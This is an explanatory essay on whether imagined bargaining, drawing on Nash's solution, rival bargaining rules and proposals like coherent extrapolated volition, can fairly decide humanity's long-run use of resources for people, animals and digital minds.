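# Bargaining over the far future, and whether it can be fair to people, animals and future minds

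## What it means to settle the future by an imagined negotiation

Some writers propose deciding how humanity should use the long-run future by asking what everyone affected would agree to in an imagined negotiation. The method comes from bargaining theory, the part of economics and game theory that deals with how parties divide the gains from cooperating. Its moral appeal comes from the social contract tradition, in which an arrangement is legitimate if the people who live under it would accept it.

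Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how likely humanity is to reach a very good future, describes a simple case. Most people in a future society have common-sense ideas about a good world. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy beings. The two groups disagree about how distant galaxies should be used. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, each group gets a future close to the best it could hope for.

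A division of this kind would be hard to redo, so its timing matters. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, thinks agreement would be easiest before the first self-replicating probes leave Earth. The Virgo Supercluster is 110 million light-years across, so delegates to a congress at its centre would travel for up to 55 million years at light speed, and their decisions would take just as long to reach home. Tomasik also doubts that an early settlement would hold forever, because digital agents that learn for billions of years may drift from their original goals.

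A simpler alternative to bargaining is for one actor to impose its values on everyone else. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of its essay thought even a global dictatorship had a good chance of ending well, because a dictator with superintelligent advisers would work out what is valuable and then pursue it. Forethought replies that people begin from different moral starting points and endorse different ways of reflecting, so two thoughtful dictators could reach very different conclusions. A dictator might also choose advisers who never question his worldview. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues that giving everyone a say reduces the risk that one wrong moral theory controls everything.

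A majority vote spreads power more widely, but it gives every vote equal weight, however much the question matters to each voter. In the galaxy case, the majority could forbid settlement beyond the Milky Way with almost no loss to itself, even though the utilitarians would lose nearly everything they care about.

Someone could instead choose a moral theory in advance and have everyone follow it. People who reject the theory would get no say, and even those who accept it would still have plenty to disagree about. Forethought points out that two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

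Bargaining is not neutral either. Choosing it means accepting that other people's aims should count even when one thinks they are mistaken. Someone who is sure of a demanding moral theory may see every compromise as wasting whole galaxies' worth of resources.

### Why parties with opposed values can both gain

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to poverty relief. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the deal makes the world better. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

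Paul is only indifferent to animals, so that case is fairly easy. Rebecca and Christopher are directly opposed. She plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and he plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, and the two charities are fighting over the same bill. Since the gifts would roughly cancel out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which they both like. The deal can still appeal to both of them if they are fairly overconfident. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then value the two original gifts together as much as a single $500 gift to her charity, so she should still take the deal as long as she thinks a dollar to Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar to her campaign.

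Tomasik applies the same reasoning to the far future. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, along with all the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats are lost. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner could impose its values on all the space reachable from Earth. Each side has an even chance of winning, so if total victory is worth 100 to either side and total defeat 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

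Now suppose the welfarists offer a compromise. They would eliminate only the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on, keep some of every species, and add lifelike robots and simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes each side might value this at about 60. The figures are made up, but it is realistic that neither side cares equally about everything in dispute, so both can gain if each concedes what matters less to it.

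A compromise can also make people more certain of getting what they want. Someone who wants only one immortal copy of herself has almost no chance of winning a race for the universe, but the winner could give her that copy using a tiny fraction of the universe's resources.

Some parties would gain little from compromise. Tomasik imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent a quarter of the value of the whole, while an even chance of getting the whole is worth half, so it prefers the gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Forethought worries about a more common view, on which twice the resources are twice as good. If two people with such views each want matter arranged in a different and very particular way, splitting it gives neither much more than they could have had alone. Worshippers of two rival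 gods, for example, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The exception is what Forethought calls a hybrid good, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which could largely satisfy people who value bliss and people who value wisdom with the same resources. The small gains from splitting resources between such views limit the case for compromise, because very rich people may satisfy their other wants and turn to aims whose value keeps growing with resources.

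### The parts of a bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash modelled problems of this kind mathematically for two people, and economists have since extended his model to any number of people. The table lists the model's parts, using the ecologists and welfarists as an example.

| Part | Symbol | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties: those whose preferences or interests enter the bargain directly | i = 1, …, n | the two movements, so n = 2 |
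| Feasible set: every outcome the parties could bring about together | X | all ways of treating wild nature, including lotteries between them |
| Utilities: how each party ranks the outcomes, as numbers | uᵢ(x) | 0 for defeat, 100 for victory |
| Disagreement point, or fallback: what each party gets without agreement | d = (d₁, …, dₙ) | (50, 50), the expected result of the race |
| Gain of each party from agreement x | uᵢ(x) − dᵢ | 10 each at the compromise |
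| Bargaining weights: how much each party's gains count | wᵢ | equal |

Outcome x is a Pareto improvement on outcome y if at least one party gains and none loses, that is, if uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every party and uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for at least one. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no feasible outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. A party has reason to accept x only if uᵢ(x) ≥ dᵢ, a condition economists call individual rationality.

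Let S be the set of all combinations of utilities that the parties can reach. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, defines a bargaining problem as the pair of S and the disagreement point, which is whatever would happen without a deal. A solution is a rule that picks one point of S for every such problem. Both Nash and Roth assume that S is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. This holds because the parties can always agree to a lottery between two outcomes. Roth calls the disagreement point the "status quo", which can mislead, because without a deal the ecologists and welfarists would race, and the world after that race would look nothing like today's.

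These conditions narrow the choice but don't settle it. Tomasik illustrates the limits of what is feasible with a curve. If the welfarists get utility a, the ecologists can get at most 100 − a²/100. When the welfarists get 50, the same as the race would give them, the ecologists can have 75. When the ecologists get 50, the welfarists can have about 71. (The compromise at 60 each lies slightly inside the curve, so both sides could still do a little better.) Every point on the curve between those two ends is Pareto optimal and at least as good as the race for both sides, so the two movements can agree to make a deal and still disagree about which one. A bargaining rule selects one of these points. The Nash solution takes the one where the product of the two sides' gains is largest, and rival rules take others.

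### What a utility number measures

The numbers come from choices between gambles, a method Nash took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. If the ecologists give the compromise a utility of 60, that means only that they are indifferent between it and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of total victory and a 40 percent chance of total defeat. The number reflects their attitude to risk as well as the strength of their wishes, and it does not measure how happy anyone would be.

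The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If u represents a party's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. The numbers alone therefore can't be used to compare one party's gain with another's. Suppose the rule is to maximise the sum of the two utilities, subject to neither side doing worse than in the race. On Tomasik's curve, this rule gives the welfarists 50 and the ecologists 75. If the welfarists' utility is measured from 0 to 200 instead of from 0 to 100, their preferences are unchanged, but the outcome moves from one end of the bargaining range to the other. The welfarists now get the most the ecologists will accept, which is about 71 on the old scale, and the ecologists get 50.

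Giving everyone the same scale from 0 to 100 does not avoid the problem, because it assumes that the gap between the worst and best outcomes matters equally to each party, even one who barely cares what happens in other galaxies.

People have long disputed whether anyone can make such comparisons properly. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most economists since about the 1930s have followed Lionel Robbins, who held that comparing utility between people is impossible, or at least unscientific, because one person cannot see into another's mind. The article makes a commonsense case for such comparisons, and it seems to have a point, since few people would hesitate to say that a broken leg is worse for one person than a mosquito bite is for another.

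If nobody can compare one individual's well-being with another's, all Pareto optimal outcomes are equally good for society, so the ecologists and welfarists have no basis for choosing among the points on their curve. Precise comparisons make a full theory of fair distribution possible. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, assumes only rough comparisons and finds that even very weak assumptions can narrow the candidate outcomes to a fairly small group.

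*Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that the claim that a method for choosing on behalf of a group needs these comparisons is false when read narrowly, but defends a broader version. Nash's rule, for example, works without them. If someone doubles the scale of one party's gains, every product of gains doubles, so the same agreement still has the largest product. But a rule that makes no comparisons has no way to favour the party whose need is greater.

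### Who is a party, how much each counts, and what happens otherwise

Giving everyone an equal say leaves several decisions open. Baum (2020), writing about AI systems that would act on the combined views of society, argues that society has no single combined view, and that designers have to decide whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them. A bargain also requires a decision about the fallback, which is the outcome if the parties don't agree.

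The example of the ecologists and welfarists shows how much each choice can affect the outcome. Suppose 900 people hold the ecologists' view and 100 the welfarists'. Under many rules, giving each person equal weight would then lead to a very different result from giving each movement equal weight. The wild animals might also be parties, with interests that neither movement fully represents. If the fallback when talks fail were to leave the ecosystems as they are, the ecologists would start at 100 and the welfarists at 0. The ecologists would then have no reason to give up any forest, and the welfarists would get almost nothing even though both sides had equal weight.

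### Imagined bargains and real ones

A hypothetical bargain is the agreement that parties would reach under conditions a theorist sets, whether or not anybody ever negotiates. In an actual bargain, real negotiators reach an agreement using whatever power they happen to have.

Actual bargains face problems that hypothetical ones avoid. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he was not about to stop anyway, which Ord thinks is much harder to check. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties against each other and send the money to charity. It closed before matching any donations, and Ord presumes this was because of unresolved questions about campaign finance law. In a hypothetical bargain, the theorist can assume that such problems don't arise. Nash explicitly assumes that his two bargainers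 are highly rational, know each other's preferences fully and are equally skilled at bargaining.

The two kinds of bargain differ most in how they treat power. Tomasik is trying to predict what real factions would accept, so each side's chance of winning a fight sets its fallback, and stronger factions get more. He concedes that this amounts to "might makes right", which offends most people's sense that everyone deserves an equal say, but he sees no way around it. Proposals for an equal-weight bargain start from that sense of fairness instead. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, under which a superintelligent AI would do what living people would agree on if they knew more and had thought for longer. Both kinds of bargain use the same mathematics but interpret the weights and the fallback differently. Later events can prove Tomasik's kind of prediction wrong, but not an agreement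 that nobody made. Anyone who wants such an agreement to carry authority has to argue for that separately.

### Being a party and being cared about

The animals and the poor have the most at stake in Victoria and Paul's deal, but neither group is a party to it. The animals' suffering counts only through Victoria's preferences, so its weight depends on how much she cares about it and can afford to pay. Either friend may end the arrangement at any time, so if Victoria loses interest in animals, Paul can go back to eating meat without breaking a promise to anyone. If the animals were parties, the calculation would include their own utility and fallback, and an outcome that was worse for them would no longer count as a Pareto improvement just because both friends preferred it.

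Concern from others can still achieve a lot. Forethought expects that if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, and treating them decently takes few resources, the minority who do care could bargain for much better treatment. In return, the minority would have to give up resources it could have used for other aims. Ord also points out that paying for good treatment can encourage bad treatment. For example, someone who thinks animals have no moral value might start eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop.

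## Proposals that give every living person an equal say

If one company or government decides what a superintelligent AI should do, everyone else is in the same position as the animals in Victoria and Paul's deal. Their interests count only as much as the people in charge care about them. Several writers have proposed instead making every living person a party to the bargain, with equal weight.

Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV). He supposed that programmers had learned how to make a superintelligence pursue any goal they gave it, and asked what that goal should be. Other people tended to answer with short lists of moral principles. Yudkowsky thought any such list could be wrong and that the programmers should refer the question back to humanity.

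### What people would want if they knew more

Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means predicting what they would want after changes such as learning where the diamond is.

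Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". To illustrate the third change, suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says this is to protect others. His real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the hatred faded, he would be horrified by his old plan, so his extrapolated volition would not include killing Steve. The fourth change is included because someone who reached every conclusion alone would miss the social influences that help to make people kind.

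The AI would make these predictions from detailed knowledge of each person's mind, and some of the predictions would be unreliable. A person's extrapolated wishes may depend on chance, which Yudkowsky calls spread, or contradict one another, which he calls muddle. They may also differ greatly from the person's present views, which he calls distance. In extreme cases, the person would find them incomprehensible.

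### Acting only where people agree

The AI would act only on wishes that cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree and there is no strong opposition. This differs from majority voting because, Yudkowsky says, a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could understand. The AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely.

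Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on the idea, keeps this structure. Almost nobody would want an AI to turn them into paperclips, so an AI following CEV would prevent that. People might never agree on the best pizza topping, so the AI would not intervene in that choice. If the predictions disagreed about everything, the programmers had probably chosen a silly way of extrapolating. According to the page, CEV is much too complicated for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligence, and a project should try it only after a more limited AI has dealt with the immediate danger.

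When people disagree about pizza toppings, an AI can stay out of it because everyone can choose their own. This works less well when they disagree about what to do with a galaxy, because either nobody uses it or whoever arrives first does, and both outcomes favour somebody. Arbital suggests weighing conflicting wishes with something like the parliamentary model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for people unsure which moral theory is right. In this imaginary parliament, each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what to do. They can use much of their limited influence on a single decision if it matters a great deal under their theory. In CEV, people's extrapolated volitions take the place of the theories.

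Arbital's example is a minority who care about animals. Once a superintelligence could meet people's needs in other ways, most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Everyone in this model starts with the same amount of influence but can end up with very unequal influence over any one question, much as the utilitarians in the galaxy case could give up their say over the Milky Way to get more say elsewhere. The parliament also needs a fallback, and Arbital now rejects Bostrom's original one, a lottery to choose a dictator, because it could give enormous power to people who want to harm others.

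The equal say covers only the first step. Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", a way of asking humanity what system it wants. Humanity's extrapolated volition could extend citizenship to chimpanzees, replace CEV with a legislature, or decide to do without such an AI. Within two days of writing the essay, he came to think that a strong enough consensus might need the power to rewrite the rules entirely without compromising with everyone else, because a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also requires compromise. But that power could also let a large majority take away a minority's equal say.

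He also considered giving each person their own wish, which would protect minorities better. He objected that nobody could reverse this arrangement, because a system of individual wishes has no way to correct mistakes in the rules for how people affect one another. A collective process could still decide later to let everyone go their own way. He also worried that a six-month-old's own wishes might not include growing into an adult human, so an AI that followed only those wishes might turn the child into something its parents would not recognise.

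### Why everyone alive, and why equally

Yudkowsky thinks the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. He imagines an objector, Dennis, who says fairness means Dennis owning the world. Yudkowsky's answer is to delete the adviser's name from any advice he gets and ask what general policy people would want him to follow.

He tests this on an extreme case. Al-Qaeda programmers are about to build a superintelligence and are cautious enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew in the same position. The American would never agree to implement the Qur'an, but he might agree to act on what he would want if he knew more and thought for longer. He might also agree to include the whole world, though not to include only Muslims. To persuade him, the Al-Qaeda programmers would have to be willing to follow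 the same advice, so they end up building an AI that takes everyone into account. Both sides can accept this partly because each expects further thought to prove its own views right.

Arbital makes a similar point with two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Each would object to an AI with the other's number built in, and neither would want a compromise number. They could still agree to build in good scientific reasoning and let the AI find the answer, especially if nobody knew yet what answer it would reach.

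The same goes for Alice, who wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition instead of Bob's. To win over Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, she would have to convince them that her volition was closer to theirs than Bob's was. But they might as well ask the AI to extrapolate their volitions too. Arbital therefore calls extrapolating everyone the obvious Schelling point, meaning an option that people can converge on without negotiating because it stands out. If they converge on it, they don't need to fight over who controls the AI.

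Arbital's extrapolation base, the set of beings whose volitions the AI extrapolates, is every person now alive. It leaves out the dead because they have no part in today's politics and can't complain. It leaves out animals partly for the same reason, and the living can still choose to give weight to either group. Very young children and uncontacted tribes can't complain either, but Arbital includes them. It argues that they will live in the future the AI creates, and that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones. It adds that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. The boundary therefore depends partly on who could cause trouble and partly on who deserves a say, and neither consideration alone would clearly produce it.

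One commenter on the Arbital page denies that the choice is obvious. In the comment, Alice wants equal weight for every living person, while Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would include all humans who have ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, would include the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these options is a strong Schelling point, and is certain that none is strong enough to rule out arguing for the others.

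The list shows a gap in Yudkowsky's test. Deleting names rules out the plan for Dennis to own the world, but not Carol's rule, which contains no names. The argument about Alice and Bob has a similar weakness. One person may find no allies for a plan to extrapolate only her own volition, but a coalition of rich people, or of everyone working on the AI, might find plenty. The commenter also doubts that equal weights would avoid conflict, since influential people would lose so much.

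Trying to be fair doesn't settle the matter either. The commenter imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and not wanting to be a jerk about it. The commenter could, for example, divide all resources equally among living people or do nothing, but people could justifiably object to both. The dispute would continue even in a much richer future, because people's aims for the world at large would still compete for resources. In reply, Arbital gained sections on including everyone and on selfish majorities, with an admission that they probably wouldn't satisfy the commenter.

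### A selfish majority and the contributors' check

Arbital describes a "selfish bastards" problem, in which 90 percent of people, even after extrapolation, would approve of a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. They would enjoy this so much that even a parliament that weighed how strongly people felt would allow it. The artificial people aren't parties to the bargain, so their interests count only through the 10 percent who object.

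In 2004, Yudkowsky answered the objection that humanity is too rotten for CEV. He argued that anyone who says this must be comparing humanity with something better, and that this idea comes from a human mind, which the AI can extrapolate. That would help if selfish people would be ashamed of themselves on reflection, but Arbital's example assumes that they would not.

If the people building the AI are in the other 10 percent, they lose many of their reasons for sharing control. They can hardly justify sharing it as fair when the result is so unfair to the slaves. Refusing also wouldn't betray any supporters, because in this example the majority did nothing to support the project. But CEV was meant to keep the builders from taking over the world themselves, so Arbital proposes a three-stage check.

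1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone on Earth. It then works out a separate CEV for the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. The contributors' CEV can accept or reject everyone's CEV but cannot edit it.
2. If the contributors' CEV rejects it, the AI starts again with all living humans. This time it discards any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors' CEV votes on the new result.
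3. If that fails too, the AI shuts down safely, and the builders either rethink or follow a backup plan.

Arbital adds precautions against strategic behaviour. When the AI works out what everyone wants, it removes any worry they have about the check, so the threat of a veto doesn't influence the result. It also removes the contributors' hopes of getting something better by voting no. They should reject an outcome only if it is too horrible to allow.

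Alice might complain about the second stage and demand that the AI include the part of her that would have ignored everyone else. The builders could answer that if acting unilaterally is acceptable, they may unilaterally leave that part out. Arbital describes this as a kind of poetic justice.

The check keeps everyone's weight equal when the AI first works out what people want, but not over the whole procedure. Contributors count once as members of humanity and again as judges, weighted by what they contributed. One of the contributors in Arbital's example is a funder, so money presumably counts as a contribution. In the second stage, the AI may also throw out part of what most of humanity wants.

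A veto is more limited than a larger bargaining weight in one way, because it only lets the contributors rule an outcome out, while a party with extra weight can pull every decision a little towards what it prefers. The contributors gain nothing from the veto if they find everyone's CEV tolerable, but if they reject it, they override all the other parties together.

This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's earlier view that programmers deserve no larger vote. But even in 2004, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He worried that such a judge might reject real moral progress. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but disgusted by interracial marriage.

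The check is easiest to defend as protection for beings outside the bargain, because people who bargain as equals could still agree to enslave others. The contributors would in effect be trustees for the artificial people, but only to the extent that they care about them.

### A bargain in two rounds

A proposal from a 2021 online discussion about AI alignment handles preferences about other people's lives within the bargain. The parties are all the people alive when the AI is launched. The fallback is that everyone dies, because the proposer expects that if people fail to build a good AI, a badly designed one will kill everyone. The proposal aims to give each person at least a private utopia, as isolated from other people's utopias as they like. Groups who want the same things could share one.

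An ordinary bargain with equal weights would not guarantee this. Suppose Bob has six neighbours who hate him. Compared with death, each neighbour values a good life at 10, or at 15 if Bob is miserable, while Bob values a good life at 10 and a miserable one at 1. Leaving lotteries aside, the product of everyone's gains is 10⁷, or 10 million, if they all live well, and 15⁶ × 1, or about 11.4 million, if Bob is miserable. The Nash solution maximises this product, so it makes Bob miserable, though still better off than dead. The proposer accepted that celebrities whom millions of people want to hurt could have this problem under the Nash solution.

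The first round removes such wishes. It divides each outcome into each person's experiences and everything else that people care about but nobody observes directly. When the AI scores an outcome for one person, it treats everyone else's experiences as if they were whatever that person would most like them to be. If xᵢ stands for person i's experiences and y for the unobserved part, the adjusted utility is the maximum of uᵢ(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible experiences x′ of the other people. The proposer calls this "denosing" because it removes nosy preferences. Each neighbour now scores 15 whenever he lives well, whatever happens to Bob, so only Bob's own preference makes a difference and Bob gets a good life.

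The second round uses everyone's real preferences, with the result of the first round as the new fallback. In the example, everyone now starts at 10. The neighbours would still like Bob to be miserable, but he can refuse because that would drop him from 10 to 1. Preferences about other people's lives still count when both sides can gain. For example, if two people's utopias each contain something that disgusts the other person but matters little to its owner, they can agree to remove both things.

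The adjustment works less well when one person's experiences contain another's. Someone might want to live through every detail of Bob's suffering from the inside, which would seem to require a suffering copy of Bob. The proposer hoped that later theoretical work would deal with such cases.

People would also have an incentive to lie about what they want. The proposer suggested giving everyone an AI lawyer to bargain for them, so that people could at least be honest with their lawyers. A critic replied that the lawyers would have the same incentive to lie. A lawyer might claim a client would rather die than accept a tolerable outcome, in the hope of getting a better one. If enough lawyers did this, no outcome would be acceptable to everyone, and the bargain would fail.

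This proposal doesn't treat everyone equally in all cases either. A few people may have preferences so extreme that they leave hardly any room for agreement, and the proposer at first thought it might be necessary to filter these people out. Denosing makes this less necessary, and the AI could instead disregard more of what they want, including their wishes about things nobody observes. Anyone born after the launch counts only through the preferences of people alive at launch.

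The critic also made a broader complaint that, for a utilitarian, a universe of private utopias could be almost as disappointing as one full of paperclips, because it would produce far less happiness per unit of resources than was possible. This did not much trouble the proposer, since hardly anyone is a utilitarian. The proposer cared more that the vast majority of people and the key stakeholders could accept the plan, and that it stood out enough for them to coordinate on it. Yudkowsky's worry about irreversible arrangements seems harder to dismiss, because this bargain is meant to decide the outcome permanently.

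### Deep Democracy and the case for trade

John's Deep Democracy is more of a goal than a procedure. He wants powerful AI systems to follow a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". The outcome would depend on how many people care about something and how much they care, so even a very unusual ideal would get some place in the future. John recommends this to people who would like AI to share their own values but can't make that happen, or who think it would be wrong to impose them. He also recommends it to people who worry that everyone would race to build an AI with their own values and destroy a great deal in the process.

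Fin Moorhouse, a research fellow at Forethought who posts as finm, asked who this advice was for. Moorhouse argued that individuals would usually do better with an AI that pursued their own aims. Companies mostly sell models for ordinary tasks, and customers would stop using models that kept interrupting those tasks to pursue a moral vision. The advice fits better if one executive has total power over the world through a single AI. Even then, Moorhouse thinks giving up that power would probably be better than using it to run a democratic AI that rules everyone.

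He also thought the idea was underspecified, because a process that responds deeply to everyone's values is "close to being good by definition", and the difficult trade-offs appear only when someone says how it would work. When John said he liked Nash bargaining, Moorhouse replied that this didn't match John's description of the ideal as "enlightened preference utilitarianism". The Nash solution hardly ever maximizes total utility, and in constructed cases it can capture only a tiny part of the available gain.

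Moorhouse points out that people can already use trade to direct resources in detail towards what they want. He doubts that the alternative to a central authority is constant conflict. War is so destructive that even hostile states usually do better by compromising, although no world government forces them to. If the concern is that rich people would dominate, he suggests the answer may be to redistribute wealth, perhaps a lot of it. Trade between people with equal wealth would give them a roughly equal say, but somebody would still have to decide who gets a share.

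Trade can also fail when many people would have to contribute to something they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives an example in which people can spend their resources on simulations of themselves or on "consensium", which everyone would like to see more of. Each person would prefer to keep spending on simulations of themselves while the others switch to consensium, so very little consensium may get made, even if everyone would be better off if they all switched. Governments have traditionally solved such problems by making people contribute. Forethought concludes that these goods are most likely to be funded if power is widely spread but a government can still tax people to fund them. This supports John's wish to give everyone a say, but it also suggests that voluntary trade isn't enough.

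Moorhouse became more sympathetic after John explained that he was mainly asking which values should guide the future and was fairly agnostic about the mechanism. Moorhouse suggested that much of the argument was about which democratic mechanism works best. He found simple majority rule very unappealing and preferred methods that give more weight to those who care most about an issue, though he had said earlier that he knew of no especially neutral way to decide how much more.

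## What equal weight means under different rules

John wanted everyone's values to shape the future, and Moorhouse replied that this settles little until someone says how to combine them. Bargaining theorists have proposed several rules that treat all parties alike, but they can lead to very different agreements.

Suppose two people, A and B, have to divide some resources. If A's share is x, she values it at x, while B values the rest at √(1 − x). Each would value having everything at 1, and both get 0 if they don't agree. Because of the square root, each additional bit is worth less to B than the last. He values a quarter of the resources at ½, the same as an even chance of getting everything or nothing. A values that gamble the same as half the resources. B is therefore risk-averse, and A is risk-neutral.

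The table gives the results of four well-known rules. As before, uᵢ is party i's utility and dᵢ is its fallback. The symbol mᵢ stands for the most that party i could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below their fallback.

| Rule | Agreement it selects | A's share | A's share if B's utility scale doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | the largest product of the gains uᵢ − dᵢ | 0.667 | 0.667 |
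| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the highest point where (uᵢ − dᵢ)/(mᵢ − dᵢ) is the same for everyone | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | the highest point where uᵢ − dᵢ is the same for everyone | 0.618 | 0.828 |
| Utilitarian sum | the largest total of the utilities uᵢ | 0.75 | 0 |

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two utilities, x√(1 − x). At the maximum, a slightly larger share for A would raise her utility by the same percentage as it lowered B's, so 1/x = 1/(2(1 − x)) and x = 2/3. The egalitarian rule makes the utilities equal, so x = √(1 − x) and x ≈ 0.618. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same share here because A and B each have a maximum utility of 1. Maximising the sum of the utilities increases A's share until any more would be worth more to B than to her. This happens when 1/(2√(1 − x)) = 1, so x = 3/4.

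No rule in the table divides the resources evenly, because the rules all work with utilities, and B gets a large part of his possible utility from a small share of the resources.

### Why the scale matters to some rules

If we now measure B's utility from 0 to 2, he values his share at 2√(1 − x), but his preferences don't change. The Nash solution stays the same, as it does under any change of scale. B's gain and his highest possible gain both double, so their ratio is unchanged and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also gives the same answer as before.

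The egalitarian rule now requires x = 2√(1 − x), which raises A's share to 0.828. B gets less because he needs fewer resources to reach any given utility. But the change helps B under the rule that maximizes the sum of utilities. Even when he already has almost everything, a small extra amount raises his utility slightly more than it would raise A's, so the sum is largest when A has nothing.

If the new scale means that B really feels everything twice as strongly, there is a reason for both results. The sum gives resources to whoever gains most from them, while the egalitarian rule gives them to whoever needs more of them to keep up. If the scale is only a choice of units, both changes are arbitrary, so these two rules need comparisons between people that the other two rules don't require.

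### The ideas of fairness behind the axioms

Theorists usually defend a bargaining rule by listing properties a good rule should have, called axioms, and proving that only that rule has them all. The table lists the axioms behind the Nash solution, named as in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008), and two others about what should happen when more outcomes become possible.

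| Axiom | Idea of fairness | Rules that satisfy it with two parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto optimality | nobody should miss out on a benefit that would cost the others nothing | Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, sum |
| Symmetry | parties in identical positions should get the same | all four, if the sum breaks ties evenly |
| Scale invariance | only preferences should count, whatever units describe them | Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
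| Contraction independence | losing options that nobody would have chosen should change nothing | Nash, egalitarian, sum |
| Individual monotonicity | a party should not lose when its own prospects improve and the other's best case stays the same | Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian |
| Strong monotonicity | nobody should lose when more becomes possible | egalitarian |

Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies the first four axioms. His proof, applied to A and B, goes like this:

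1. Choose new units in which A's 0.667 and B's 0.577 at the Nash solution both become 1. Scale invariance allows this.
2. In these units, no possible agreement gives the two a total above 2. If one did, moving a little way towards it would raise the product above 1, and the Nash solution would not have had the largest product.
3. Imagine that A and B could reach every combination of gains with a total of 2 or less. Their positions would be identical, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would give each of them 1.
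4. Their real options are part of this imaginary set and include the point where both get 1. By contraction independence, they should still choose it.

In the new units, the Nash solution gives both parties the same gain and the largest total, so the egalitarian rule and the sum-maximizing rule would both select it. But the units come from the solution itself and don't measure how much A or B cares.

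Nash used symmetry to express equal bargaining skill, but in a hypothetical bargain about the far future it would have to express something more like equal moral standing. Without symmetry, the remaining axioms allow a family of rules that maximise the product of the terms (uᵢ − dᵢ)^wᵢ, where wᵢ is party i's bargaining weight. B would need twice A's weight to get half the resources.

B gets only a third under equal weights because he is risk-averse. Kıbrıs gives an example with the same numbers, in which the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff. If both are risk-neutral, the Nash solution is a tariff of ½. If the candidate is risk-averse as B is, the tariff falls to ⅓, which benefits the EU. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler showed in 1981 that a party generally does better under the Nash rule when its opponent is more risk-averse. This makes sense as a prediction, since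 a cautious negotiator will give up more to avoid a breakdown, but it is harder to accept as a standard of fairness, particularly if B values his first units so highly because he needs them to live.

Critics of the Nash rule have focused on contraction independence. Suppose A can't use more than two thirds of the resources. She already gets exactly that under the Nash rule, so her share doesn't change. She now has all she can use, while B has 58 percent of his maximum, so he might reasonably complain. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A's share would fall to 48.1 percent of the resources, and each would get 72 percent of their maximum.

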